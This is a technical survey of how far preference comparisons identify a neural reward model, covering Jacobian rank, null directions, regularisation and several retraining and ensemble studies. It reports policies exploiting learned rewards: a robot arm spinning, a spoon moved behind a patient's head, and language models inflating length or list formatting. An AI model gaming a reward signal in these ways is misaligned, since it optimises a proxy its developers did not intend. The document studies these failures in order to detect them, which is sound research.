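Every hidden unit has such a direction, so the parameter Jacobian of a ReLU network is always singular. LLaMA's layers are different but also redundant. Each attention head contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves the output unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so this alone creates about 16.8 million null directions.

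The functional dimension counts the directions in parameter space that change the function. It is the largest rank that the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters can reach on any finite set of inputs. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) show in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* that this number varies across parameter space. Their example network has seven parameters, with one input, two hidden units and one output that also passes through a ReLU. At one setting, the function has two bends, two slopes and a height that can all vary independently, so the functional dimension is 5. The other two dimensions are the two rescalings, which leave the function unchanged. At another setting, one hidden unit has no effect on the output, and the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises linearly. Only the bend's position and the slope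 can vary, so the functional dimension is 2.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) establishes the largest possible functional dimension for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two. Earlier results covered only some architectures. This maximum equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, so rescaling is the only unavoidable continuous redundancy. The paper also proves that each of these architectures has a region of parameter space, with positive volume, in which the function determines every parameter up to rescaling and reordering of the units.

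A reward head is a small network that turns a language model's features into a score. One with 4,096 input features and 256 hidden units has 1,049,089 parameters but a functional dimension of at most 1,048,833. Comparisons also cancel the constant that the last layer adds to every score, so no comparison dataset can give a rank above 1,048,832. An auditor should compare the rank with this number, not with the number of parameters.

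Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, provide a test for a given set of inputs. They hold the largest outgoing weight of every hidden unit fixed, which removes the rescalings, and compute the Jacobian for the remaining parameters by backpropagation. Outside a set of parameters with zero volume, full column rank means that no other nearby parameters give the same outputs on those inputs, except by rescaling. The test assumes that the outputs themselves are known, but comparisons reveal only differences between outputs. For a reward model, the auditor would therefore use differences between the Jacobian's rows and also hold the last layer's bias fixed.

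A network can fail this test even if it is no larger than it needs to be. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that have further redundancies even though no network with fewer units in the same layers computes the same function. Two units in the last hidden layer are on for every input, so together they compute a linear map, and many other pairs of units would compute the same one. These networks occupy a region of parameter space with positive volume. Their theorem requires at least two outputs, while a reward model has one, but the same kind of redundancy can arise there. If two units with outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always on, adding $\delta/v_1$ to an incoming weight of the first and subtracting $\delta/v_2$ from the matching weight of the second leaves the score unchanged. It is an open question how much of parameter space is free of such extra redundancy.

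### Fewer comparisons than parameters

Redundant parameters are harmless because varying them doesn't change the reward function. Other null directions change it, and a large network has many of these because each comparison adds only one row to the Jacobian. With 7 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the sample information matrix has rank at most 80,000, leaving at least 6,999,920,000 null directions. Even in the small reward head, 80,000 comparisons would leave at least 968,832 null directions besides the rescalings and the constant. A rank test on the sample would therefore fail every such model, whether or not the model is good.

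More comparisons of the same kind would remove some of these directions but not others. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, found this distinction in image classifiers. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, then computed the rank on the training images, on 20,000 other digits and on images of random noise. The rank was nearly always the highest possible on noise but lower on digits. For networks with fewer than about 21,000 parameters, the training images gave nearly the same rank as the larger test set, so more digits would probably not have revealed the missing directions that the noise images did.

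For a reward model, the counterpart of random noise is nonsense text. Comparing random strings might raise the rank to its maximum, but annotators would mostly be guessing, and their guesses would not help estimate the reward of real answers.

Formal rank tests also become unwieldy at this size. Suppose an auditor keeps only a last layer with 4,096 weights and treats the 80,000 compared pairs as a sample from a population of pairs. The information matrix is symmetric and has 8.4 million distinct entries. The Cragg–Donald test inverts the covariance matrix of their sampling errors, which has about 70 trillion entries. An estimate of that matrix from 80,000 comparisons has a rank of at most 80,000, so it has no inverse. The Kleibergen–Paap test takes much less computation if only one direction might be missing, because it then requires only the variance of a single number. If 1,000 directions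 might be missing, it has to test a matrix with a million entries.

Sampling error also spreads out the eigenvalues. If all 4,096 features were independent and equally informative, every eigenvalue of the population matrix would equal 1. Random-matrix theory predicts that the sample eigenvalues would still run from about 0.009 to 3.6 after 5,000 comparisons, and from about 0.6 to 1.5 after 80,000. The value of 0.009 correctly shows that the 5,000 comparisons provide little information about one direction, but collecting more pairs of the same kind would solve the problem.

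### Kinks and jumps

Standard theorems on local identification assume that the moment conditions are smooth, but a ReLU has a kink where its weighted sum crosses zero. For a given set of inputs, parameter space divides into activation regions, and all parameters in a region turn on the same units for each input. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) explain in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that the outputs are polynomial in the parameters within each region. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2024) prove that the rank of the Jacobian is constant almost everywhere within a region but can change from one region to the next.

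A trained network almost never sits exactly on a kink, so the missing derivative there is a minor problem. The bigger problem is that a rank describes only one region. Suppose a reward includes the term $v\max(0,d-t)$, a bonus for detail $d$ beyond a threshold $t$. No compared response has more than 5 units of detail, and training ends with $t=6$ and $v=1$. The term is zero for every compared response, so changing $v$ or $t$ slightly has no effect on the predicted choices. But a response with 10 units of detail would get a bonus of 4 that no human judgement supports, and a language model trained on the scores could learn to exploit it. A developer relying on the rank might miss this and conclude that the term is redundant.

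A unit that is off only for the training data may do harm, unlike one that is off for every possible input. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compute the unit's effect on new responses. The earlier check for irregular points would not reveal a unit that is off for the training data unless the check's random parameter changes were large enough to cross into another region. The timing of the rank computation also matters, because in the experiments with digits, the rank on the training images typically fell during training. A rank computed at the start may therefore be too high.

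Replacing the logistic curve with a hard threshold causes a different failure, in which the sample Jacobian is zero although the population Jacobian is not. Suppose each pair offers one extra unit of accuracy for a loss of $z$ in other qualities, with $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2. The developer predicts that annotators accept the trade whenever $z$ is below the value of accuracy, $\theta$. In the population, the predicted share of acceptances is $\theta/2$, so its derivative is 0.5 and the observed share identifies $\theta$. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the predicted share jumps by 0.0001 each time $\theta$ passes another pair's $z$ and is flat in between. Automatic differentiation would return a derivative of zero, and a rank test would wrongly flag $\theta$ as unidentified.

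The developer can avoid this by measuring the slope over a wider interval. If $\theta$ moves by 0.1, about 500 predictions change, which gives a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.02. If $\theta$ moves by 0.001, only about five change, and the standard error is 0.22. The quasi-Jacobian also averages slopes over a region, so it should still work when there are such jumps. Bradley–Terry probabilities are smooth functions of the rewards, so the problem arises only if developers fit or check a model by how often it ranks pairs correctly.

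### What training hides

Rank theory also takes for granted that the fitted parameters solve the moment conditions. In practice, developers add penalties and often stop training early.

Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by $\lambda$, including those that were zero. In the four-response example with no B–C comparisons, a penalty with $\lambda=1$ on the total loss raises the eigenvalue for the gap between the groups from 0 to 1, the same increase that four B–C comparisons would have produced. With $\lambda=100$, the Hessian is about what it would be after 400 such comparisons, and the apparent standard error of the B–C gap is 0.1. Resampling the data would be even more misleading, because the penalty would keep the fitted gap close to zero every time, making a gap that no annotator had judged look extremely stable.

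Early stopping has the greatest effect on weakly identified directions. Near the solution, each step of gradient descent reduces the remaining error in each direction by a fraction proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. With four B–C comparisons, the eigenvalue is about 5,000 for differences within a group and 1 for the gap between groups. If each step halves the error within the groups, it removes only 0.01% of the error in the gap. After 100 steps, the within-group differences have essentially reached their estimates, while the gap has moved only 1% of the way from its starting value to its estimate.

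A gradient step does not move the parameters in a null direction. Grigsby and colleagues point out that each step lies in a subspace whose dimension is at most the rank of the Jacobian on the training data. This subspace changes during training, so later steps may move the parameters in directions that were null at first. Even so, the scores for untested contrasts probably depend heavily on the language model used to initialise the reward model.

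Stopping early also changes the Jacobian. Away from the solution, the prediction errors $c-\sigma$ no longer average out, so the term $E[(c-\sigma)\nabla^2\Delta r]$ remains. This term can make the loss look curved in a direction that the comparisons do not test. Building the information matrix from the gradients $\nabla\Delta r$ is therefore safer than using the Hessian of the training loss.

### Testing a reward contrast

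The earlier rule for a single reward contrast, that its gradient $g$ must be orthogonal to every null direction, avoids some of these problems. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla\Delta r$ of the compared pairs. A contrast satisfies the rule exactly when $g$ lies in the row space of $J$, so that $g=J^\top a$ for some list of weights $a$. To first order, the contrast is then a weighted sum of reward gaps that annotators have judged. For example, comparing A with B and B with C identifies the contrast between A and C, because that contrast is the sum of the two gaps.

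Redundant parameters don't cause false positives in this test. Rescaling a unit leaves every reward unchanged, so the rescaling direction is orthogonal to the gradient of every contrast. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt also cancels if the contrast compares two responses to that prompt.

Take the toy reward for accuracy and politeness, with true weights of 2 and 1 and only pairs that differ by one unit of each. Every row of $J$ is $(1,1)$. After 1,000 comparisons, the total information matrix is

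$$\mathcal I=1000\times0.045\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table lists three contrasts between new responses. The fourth column gives the square root of $g^\top\mathcal I^\dagger g$, where $\mathcal I^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\mathcal I$.

| Difference between the responses | $g$ | In the row space? | Standard error from the pseudo-inverse | Actual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
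| Two more units of each quality | (2, 2) | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One more unit of accuracy | (1, 0) | No | 0.07 | Unlimited |
| One more of accuracy, one less of politeness | (1, −1) | No | 0 | Unlimited |

The data identify the first contrast, whose true value is 6, even though they identify neither weight. The other two rows show why the auditor must check the row space before using the formula. The pseudo-inverse ignores null directions, so it gives a standard error of zero for the contrast about which the data provide no information.

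A safer calculation is to add $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the matrix, take the ordinary inverse, and compare the variances as $\lambda$ shrinks. As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the variance of the third contrast rises from 2 to 20 to 200, while that of the first stays close to 0.09. This also avoids deciding which eigenvalues count as zero.

Whether a standard error of 0.30 is acceptable depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-N sampling, it is small compared with a gap of 6. If a developer instead trains a language model with a drift penalty of strength $\tau=0.1$, an error of 0.30 multiplies the relative probability of the two responses by $e^{3}$, or about 20.

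For a full network, the strict version of this test fails too. With 80,000 comparisons and 7 billion parameters, the gradient for a new pair of responses will almost never lie exactly in the row space, so nearly every new contrast would fail. The auditor can instead use the version with $\lambda$ and ask how much of $g$ lies outside the row space. That calculation does not require a matrix with 7 billion rows, because

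$$g^\top(J^\top WJ+\lambda I)^{-1}g=\frac1\lambda\Big[g^\top g-k^\top(K+\lambda W^{-1})^{-1}k\Big],$$

where $K=JJ^\top$, $k=Jg$, and $W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $p(1-p)$. $K$ has one row per comparison and takes about 26 gigabytes to store. It is a version of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that researchers use to study how networks train, and Alexandr and Montúfar note that this kernel has the same rank as the Jacobian. The gradients are the bottleneck. Storing all 80,000 would take more than a petabyte, so the auditor would have to build $K$ one layer at a time.

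The answer now depends on $\lambda$, which expresses an assumption about how far the parameters could plausibly move in untested directions. It also depends on how the network represents the function, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the lengths of the gradients, and therefore the result, without changing any reward. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that this rescaling does not change the rank. These numbers are better for ranking contrasts from well tested to poorly tested than for building confidence intervals.

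### A contrast can be identified when the function is not

Econometricians have developed a similar idea for functions without a fixed list of parameters. *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) studies an unknown function that solves a linear moment condition but may not be the only solution. The researcher wants a single number that depends linearly on the function, such as an average causal effect. Here "weakly identified" means that several functions may fit, whereas Stock and colleagues use the term to mean that the data are too scarce.

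The closest match among reward-learning problems is the one where the evaluator sees only a log of what an agent did, so the evaluator's choices reveal only average rewards. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2013 argument by Canay and coauthors that the condition for a unique solution is generally untestable in problems of this kind. That is a good reason to stop asking whether the whole function is identified.

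With finitely many parameters, their condition for the number of interest reduces to the row-space test. Consider the problem

$$\min_{\xi}\;\tfrac12\,\xi^\top\mathcal I\,\xi-g^\top\xi.$$

If $g$ lies in the row space, the expression has a minimum of $-\frac12g^\top\mathcal I^\dagger g$. Otherwise, it decreases without limit along some null direction. Bennett and colleagues call the number strongly identified if the corresponding minimization problem over functions has a solution.

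With infinitely many directions, this condition requires more than the absence of null directions. Let direction $j$ carry information $4^{-j}$ per comparison, and let the contrast put weight $g_j$ on it. No direction is null, so every such contrast is identified. The variance per comparison is $\sum_j4^j g_j^2$, which is infinite if $g_j=2^{-j}$ and 0.8 if $g_j=3^{-j}$. Strong identification requires the larger sum $\sum_j16^j g_j^2$ to be finite, which is true for $g_j=5^{-j}$ but not for $g_j=3^{-j}$. The contrast must therefore depend very little on the directions about which the data are least informative.

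Bennett and colleagues prove that, under this condition and limits on the functions' complexity, the number can be estimated with ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ errors and valid confidence intervals. The function need not be unique, because a penalty selects one of the functions that fit and all of them give the same number. Developers can therefore use weight decay to pick a convenient reward from those that fit, provided that they rely only on contrasts that the data identify.

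Their estimator also uses the residuals to correct for errors in the fitted function. The same idea could reduce the error from early stopping. Suppose annotators pick the better of two responses 73.1% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, but training stopped at a fitted gap of 0.8, which predicts 69.0%. Dividing the shortfall of 0.041 by the slope $p(1-p)=0.214$ gives a correction of 0.19, which brings the gap to 0.99. For a general contrast, the correction is $g^\top\mathcal I^\dagger$ times the total score at the fitted parameters.

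Applying these results to reward models takes some extrapolation. The theorems require a moment condition that is linear in the unknown function, but Bradley–Terry probabilities are not linear in the reward. Bennett and colleagues also assume strong identification instead of testing for it, so a developer would still have to check whether the data cover the contrast.

### The last layer and its blind spot

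Keeping only the last layer avoids most of the problems of size. With 4,096 weights and 80,000 comparisons, the matrix is small enough to invert and can have full rank. The best evidence that this approach is useful comes from Shen and colleagues' experiments on choosing which comparisons to label. They fed language-model embeddings into a reward network with three hidden layers and used existing reward models in place of human annotators. After each batch of 125 to 1,000 new labels, they retrained the whole network. They then tested it on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ranked the responses and how good its top choice was. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

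Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results of the two best methods, which maximise the determinant of the information matrix. This matrix accounts for both how varied the pairs are and how uncertain their outcomes are. The two methods outperformed one that used the covariance of feature differences without the weights $p(1-p)$, and so favoured varied pairs even if their outcomes were nearly certain. They also outperformed one that chose the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, whether or not those pairs tested anything new.

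The determinant summarises all directions at once, so it does not test any particular contrast. Shen and colleagues mention an alternative, G-optimality, which minimises the variance of predictions for chosen responses. They preferred the determinant partly because it does not require choosing those responses. A developer who knows which contrasts matter could select comparisons that reduce $g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g$ for them. One version of the determinant adds a multiple of the identity matrix so that it is never zero. This helps with selecting labels, but it hides missing directions, as weight decay does.

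A more serious weakness is that the last-layer matrix treats the learned features as fixed. Take a reward $\theta\,(x_1+wx_2)$, where an earlier layer computes the feature $x_1+wx_2$ and the last layer has the single weight $\theta$. Annotators make 10,000 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit of $x_1$ and have the same $x_2$. Training gives $\theta=1$ but leaves $w$ at its initial value of 0.5, because these comparisons don't depend on $w$. The last-layer matrix still has full rank, and it implies a reward gap of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.01, between two responses that differ only by one unit of $x_2$.

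In fact, the comparisons do not constrain that gap. Every row of the Jacobian with respect to both parameters is $(1,0)$, while the gradient of the contrast is $(0.5,1)$, which is outside the row space. Any value of $w$ fits the data equally well, so the estimate of 0.5 comes entirely from the initial network.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features, and suggest that it works because the embeddings are already close to linear features of the reward. This explanation is plausible for broad qualities such as helpfulness. It is less reassuring for unusual outputs that a language model might produce when optimized for high scores, because the comparisons may never have tested the features that matter for those outputs. Including the gradients of earlier layers in the test would expose the problem in this example, as would comparing networks that started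 with different values of $w$.

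## Experiments on trained reward models

Developers can look for ambiguity without derivatives by training several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different starting point, and checking whether they score any responses differently. Simulated tasks allow a more direct check because the researcher knows the true reward and can see how a policy trained on the learned reward behaves. The main experiments of both kinds did not include computing parameter Jacobians, so any claim about what a Jacobian would have shown is inferred from their designs.

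### When the true reward is known

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robot arms that reach for a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. They produced trajectories by making an expert policy act at random some of the time, then labelled every pair of trajectories according to the true reward, without noise. The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons of 324 trajectories. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

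| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing policy trained on it than to the successful policy, so the failure came from the reward and not from the policy training. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% for feeding, but only from 0% to 1% for scratching.

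The learned and true rewards were not observationally equivalent. The true reward would get all 1,770 test comparisons right, while the learned reward for reaching got about 60 wrong. But a developer who saw only the 96.6% test accuracy would have had little reason to worry.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Joint speed did not affect the true reward but was slightly correlated with it in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning then raised speed far beyond anything in the comparisons. A rank test would probably have missed this, because the compared trajectories did differ in speed. The uncertainty grows with the size of the extrapolation. If the weight on speed had a standard error of 0.01, a contrast between trajectories differing in speed by 10 units would have a standard error of 0.1, and one between trajectories differing by 1,000 units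 would have a standard error of 10. The auditor would have to test the contrast between spinning and reaching to detect the problem.

The feeding arm example comes closer to having a null direction. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the spoon's distance from the mouth equals its signed position relative to the mouth. The model learned to reward a lower signed position, and the arm moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. If every compared trajectory had stayed in front, the data could not have determined how to divide the weight between the two features, and a rank test on a model with both would have detected the ambiguity. A few trajectories behind the head would have made the rank full but left the division poorly measured.

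Deleting irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading input.

Removing relevant inputs from the reward model hurt performance more. When the reward model had no information about the food, the feeding success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it also had no information about the food. No Jacobian of the reward model could reveal this failure, since the model has no parameter for food, and retrained copies would have lacked the same information.

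Label noise also made the policies worse, even though a theorem shows that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward. That theorem assumes unlimited data. In the noisy reaching datasets, the simulated annotators chose the worse trajectory in only about 3% of pairs, so there were few mistakes from which to infer how far apart the trajectories' rewards were. Tien and colleagues also found that some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

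### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

When the reward and the policy train together, the policy can perform well even if the reward is poor in states the policy rarely visits. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 comparisons per run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse, although the number of comparisons stayed the same.

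The likely reason is that a well-trained policy mostly produces good running, so the annotators rarely compare good running with bad. A new policy starts out running badly, so it needs those comparisons. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the datasets they plotted. A Jacobian could help test it by showing whether the data determined the reward difference between clumsy and competent running less precisely as the original policy improved.

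A second experiment used a two-room grid in which the agent earned reward by staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely visited the outer room, so few comparisons covered it. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

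A Jacobian would have been very informative here. Each cell of the grid was a separate input to the network. If a cell never appeared in a comparison, its input weights received no gradient. Those weights were therefore null directions of the Jacobian, and the cell's reward depended on their random starting values. Rarely compared cells would have produced small singular values.

Averaging reduced the reward errors in unvisited cells. Suppose 200 of these cells have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is typically about 2.7, which could exceed the reward of the best visited cell. Averaging five networks reduces this by a factor of $\sqrt5$, to about 1.2. The agent is then less likely to seek out unvisited cells, although their rewards remain unidentified.

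In a smaller grid with a single goal, training the original policy for longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping. New policies still found the goal.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness for language models. They built a test of 1,865 prompts on which, in most categories, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose the best of 16 responses to other benchmark questions. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. All the candidate responses came from one ordinary language model, so this is weak evidence about outputs optimised for high scores. The reward models also varied widely in quality, and a strong correlation across such a range doesn't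 mean that two models with the same accuracy are interchangeable.

The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 of the reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply, even with some of the top-scoring reward models, if the reward model and the policy had started from different language models or been trained on different prompts. A rank computed from the reward model and its comparisons would be the same whichever policy the developer trained, so it could not predict this drop. An auditor would need contrasts between responses that the policy writes.

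### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough retraining study of language reward models. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

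Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
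| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 25 models. Models with different pretraining therefore disagreed on the best response more than half the time, even though they were almost equally accurate. The constant added for each prompt cannot explain this disagreement, because it doesn't affect which response scores highest.

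Some of the disagreement remains when models share the same pretraining. Among the largest summary models, pairs with the same pretraining disagreed 43% of the time, compared with 60% for pairs with different pretraining. The choice of fine-tuning seed also mattered more in larger models.

The disagreement is less worrying when measured in rewards. Using one of the largest models to choose the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from that model from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with different pretraining gave the same choices an average score of 2.35, which preserves about three quarters of the improvement. Several of the 64 summaries were probably good, and the models ranked different ones first.

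Training a language model on the scores made the reward models' rankings of new summaries increasingly different, especially with a weak drift penalty and different pretraining. One would expect this if optimisation pushes the language model towards responses that the comparisons did not test.

### What retraining can detect

The toy reward for accuracy and politeness shows why the starting point matters. When every compared pair differs by one unit of each quality, the data fix only the sum of the weights, 3, and every gradient step changes both weights equally. A model that starts at $(a,b)$ therefore ends at

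$$\Big(\frac{3+a-b}{2},\ \frac{3-a+b}{2}\Big),$$

and the initial difference $a-b$ survives training unchanged.

If the starting weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the final weight on accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.71, which reveals the ambiguity. But if every run starts at (0, 0), the models all agree on the wrong weights, (1.5, 1.5) instead of the true (2, 1). A Jacobian would show the null direction in both cases.

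Shared pretraining probably has a similar effect in real networks, though the effect is seldom as clean. Changing the fine-tuning seed changes the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer, but the other layers still start from the same pretrained weights. This would explain why reward models with the same pretraining agree more often, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data identify a contrast.

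Disagreement between reward models is also ambiguous, because when training stops early, the starting values still affect the parameters in weakly identified directions as well as in null ones. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped training at the checkpoint with the best validation result, so both could have contributed to the disagreement. The information matrix could help separate the two kinds of direction.

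### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models disagree where the data are sparse, combining them should discourage a language model from exploiting any one reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five reward models, combining their scores by the average, median or minimum, or by the average minus the standard deviation. The choice of method usually made little difference, and it mattered more whether the models in a group had different pretraining.

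With the largest models, the summary that a single reward model scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an average of five models with shared pretraining and 90.0% for an average of five with different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data determined the wins, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

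The benefit was larger in policy optimisation. With the smallest helpfulness models, reducing the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 for a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for an average of five with shared pretraining, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 for an average of five with different pretraining. Scores from a separate judge not trained on the comparisons, Google's PaLM 2, showed more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse.

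Some errors persisted with every kind of ensemble. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the outputs were lists. Three of the ensemble's five reward models produced the same rise when used alone.

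A rank test would probably have missed the problem with length. Almost every pair of summaries differs in length, so the weight on length should be among the best measured in the model. Annotators slightly preferred the longer summary within the range they saw, and the reward models extrapolated that preference to summaries twice as long. The error lies in the assumed shape of the reward outside the data, and a small standard error on the slope doesn't show that this shape is correct.

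Lists are an even harder case. The helpfulness models had about 22,000 comparisons. If the two responses' formats were independent, about 15% of the pairs, or 3,200, would contain one list and one ordinary reply. Those pairs would be enough to measure a simple preference for lists with a standard error of about 0.04, provided that format was unrelated to everything else. Since lists were as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones, the estimate would be close to zero. The higher scores the models give to lists must therefore depend on something more complicated than format alone, and an auditor who tested only format would find nothing.

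### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used a design that needed less compute. They trained a reward model from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the network, added nine more final layers, or heads, and trained all ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, on the same data for half a pass.

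The ten heads gave different scores to the same responses. On four sets of test prompts, the average variance of a preferred response's score across the heads was above 4 (a standard deviation of about 2). The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied across the heads, so the heads differed by more than added constants. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and random optimisation, and call it genuine disagreement about preferences.

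Much of the disagreement between heads may instead come from unfinished training. With the network frozen, fitting a head is logistic regression, which has a convex loss, so heads that all reach the minimum on the same comparisons must agree on every contrast that the data identify. These heads had little chance to reach it, because the optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which adds up to about 0.01 over the whole run with the reported settings. Common defaults give the starting weights a random spread of 0.01 to 0.02. A total movement of 0.01 can still improve a head's predictions a lot if all 2,048 weights move in a helpful direction, but it would not erase the random differences between heads.

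Training to the minimum would create the opposite problem. In the earlier example, only four comparisons link responses A and B with C and D. Ten heads trained fully on those comparisons would all give the same B–C gap, but only because they were fitted to the same four picks. The gap's standard error is about 1. To measure that uncertainty, the developer has to resample the comparisons for each model, as McKinney and colleagues did for their ensembles. The Fisher information gives a similar answer without retraining, if the sample is large enough for its approximation to hold.

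The spread of scores across an ensemble's heads can be useful even when its source is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times in the usual way and 80 times with a stronger drift penalty on responses whose scores varied more across the heads. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, with no significant change in average reward. However, they used a larger reward model as a proxy for the true reward, so they would not have detected mistakes that it shared with the heads. Their supporting theorem also assumes that errors are independent across responses, which is hard to reconcile with a whole ensemble giving higher scores to longer summaries.

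### Different base models, same preferences

Changing the pretraining seed is a milder intervention than switching between language models from different companies, which is the choice developers face in practice. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how this choice affects the rewards. They used reward models to score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

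Across ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured the relationship words. The developers had used various datasets and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models with identical preferences and settings. In these pairs, the difference narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. The language models had the same leanings before any reward training.

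More data reduced the difference, which was still clear after 13,000 comparisons and mostly gone after about 100,000. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons, and an existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking difference after more than 630,000. That pair was trained with a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, and the penalty may also preserve the model's leanings.

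A difference that shrinks with more of the same data suggests weak identification rather than a true null direction. But the runs on larger datasets also trained for longer. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so the smallest took about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the rankings took 3,000 to 4,000 steps to settle, so training on the smallest dataset, with 13,000 comparisons, may have ended too early. Training for more steps on that same dataset would have tested this.

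Comparing reward models built on different base models can expose an ambiguity that each model's own Jacobian does not reveal. Suppose one base model has a feature for warmth and another has a feature for independence, and in every compared pair one response is one unit higher on both features. If annotators prefer that response 73% of the time, each reward model learns a weight of 1 on its own feature, with a standard error of about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons. Both Jacobians have full rank, but the first reward model scores "love" above "freedom" and the second does the reverse. A rank test would find the null direction only in a model with both features.

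Real base models differ in many ways at once, so a disagreement between them does not show which features caused it. Malik and colleagues found that the base model can matter more than the preference data. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and neither of the two preference datasets had a clear advantage. That looks more like a difference in ability than in values, and more preference comparisons of the same kind might not remove it.

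### Measuring both on the same models

None of these six studies measured both a parameter Jacobian and disagreement between retrained models. Tien and colleagues computed gradients of the learned reward with respect to its inputs, such as joint speed, rather than its parameters. Those gradients show what the reward responds to, but not whether the comparisons could also have supported a reward that responds differently.

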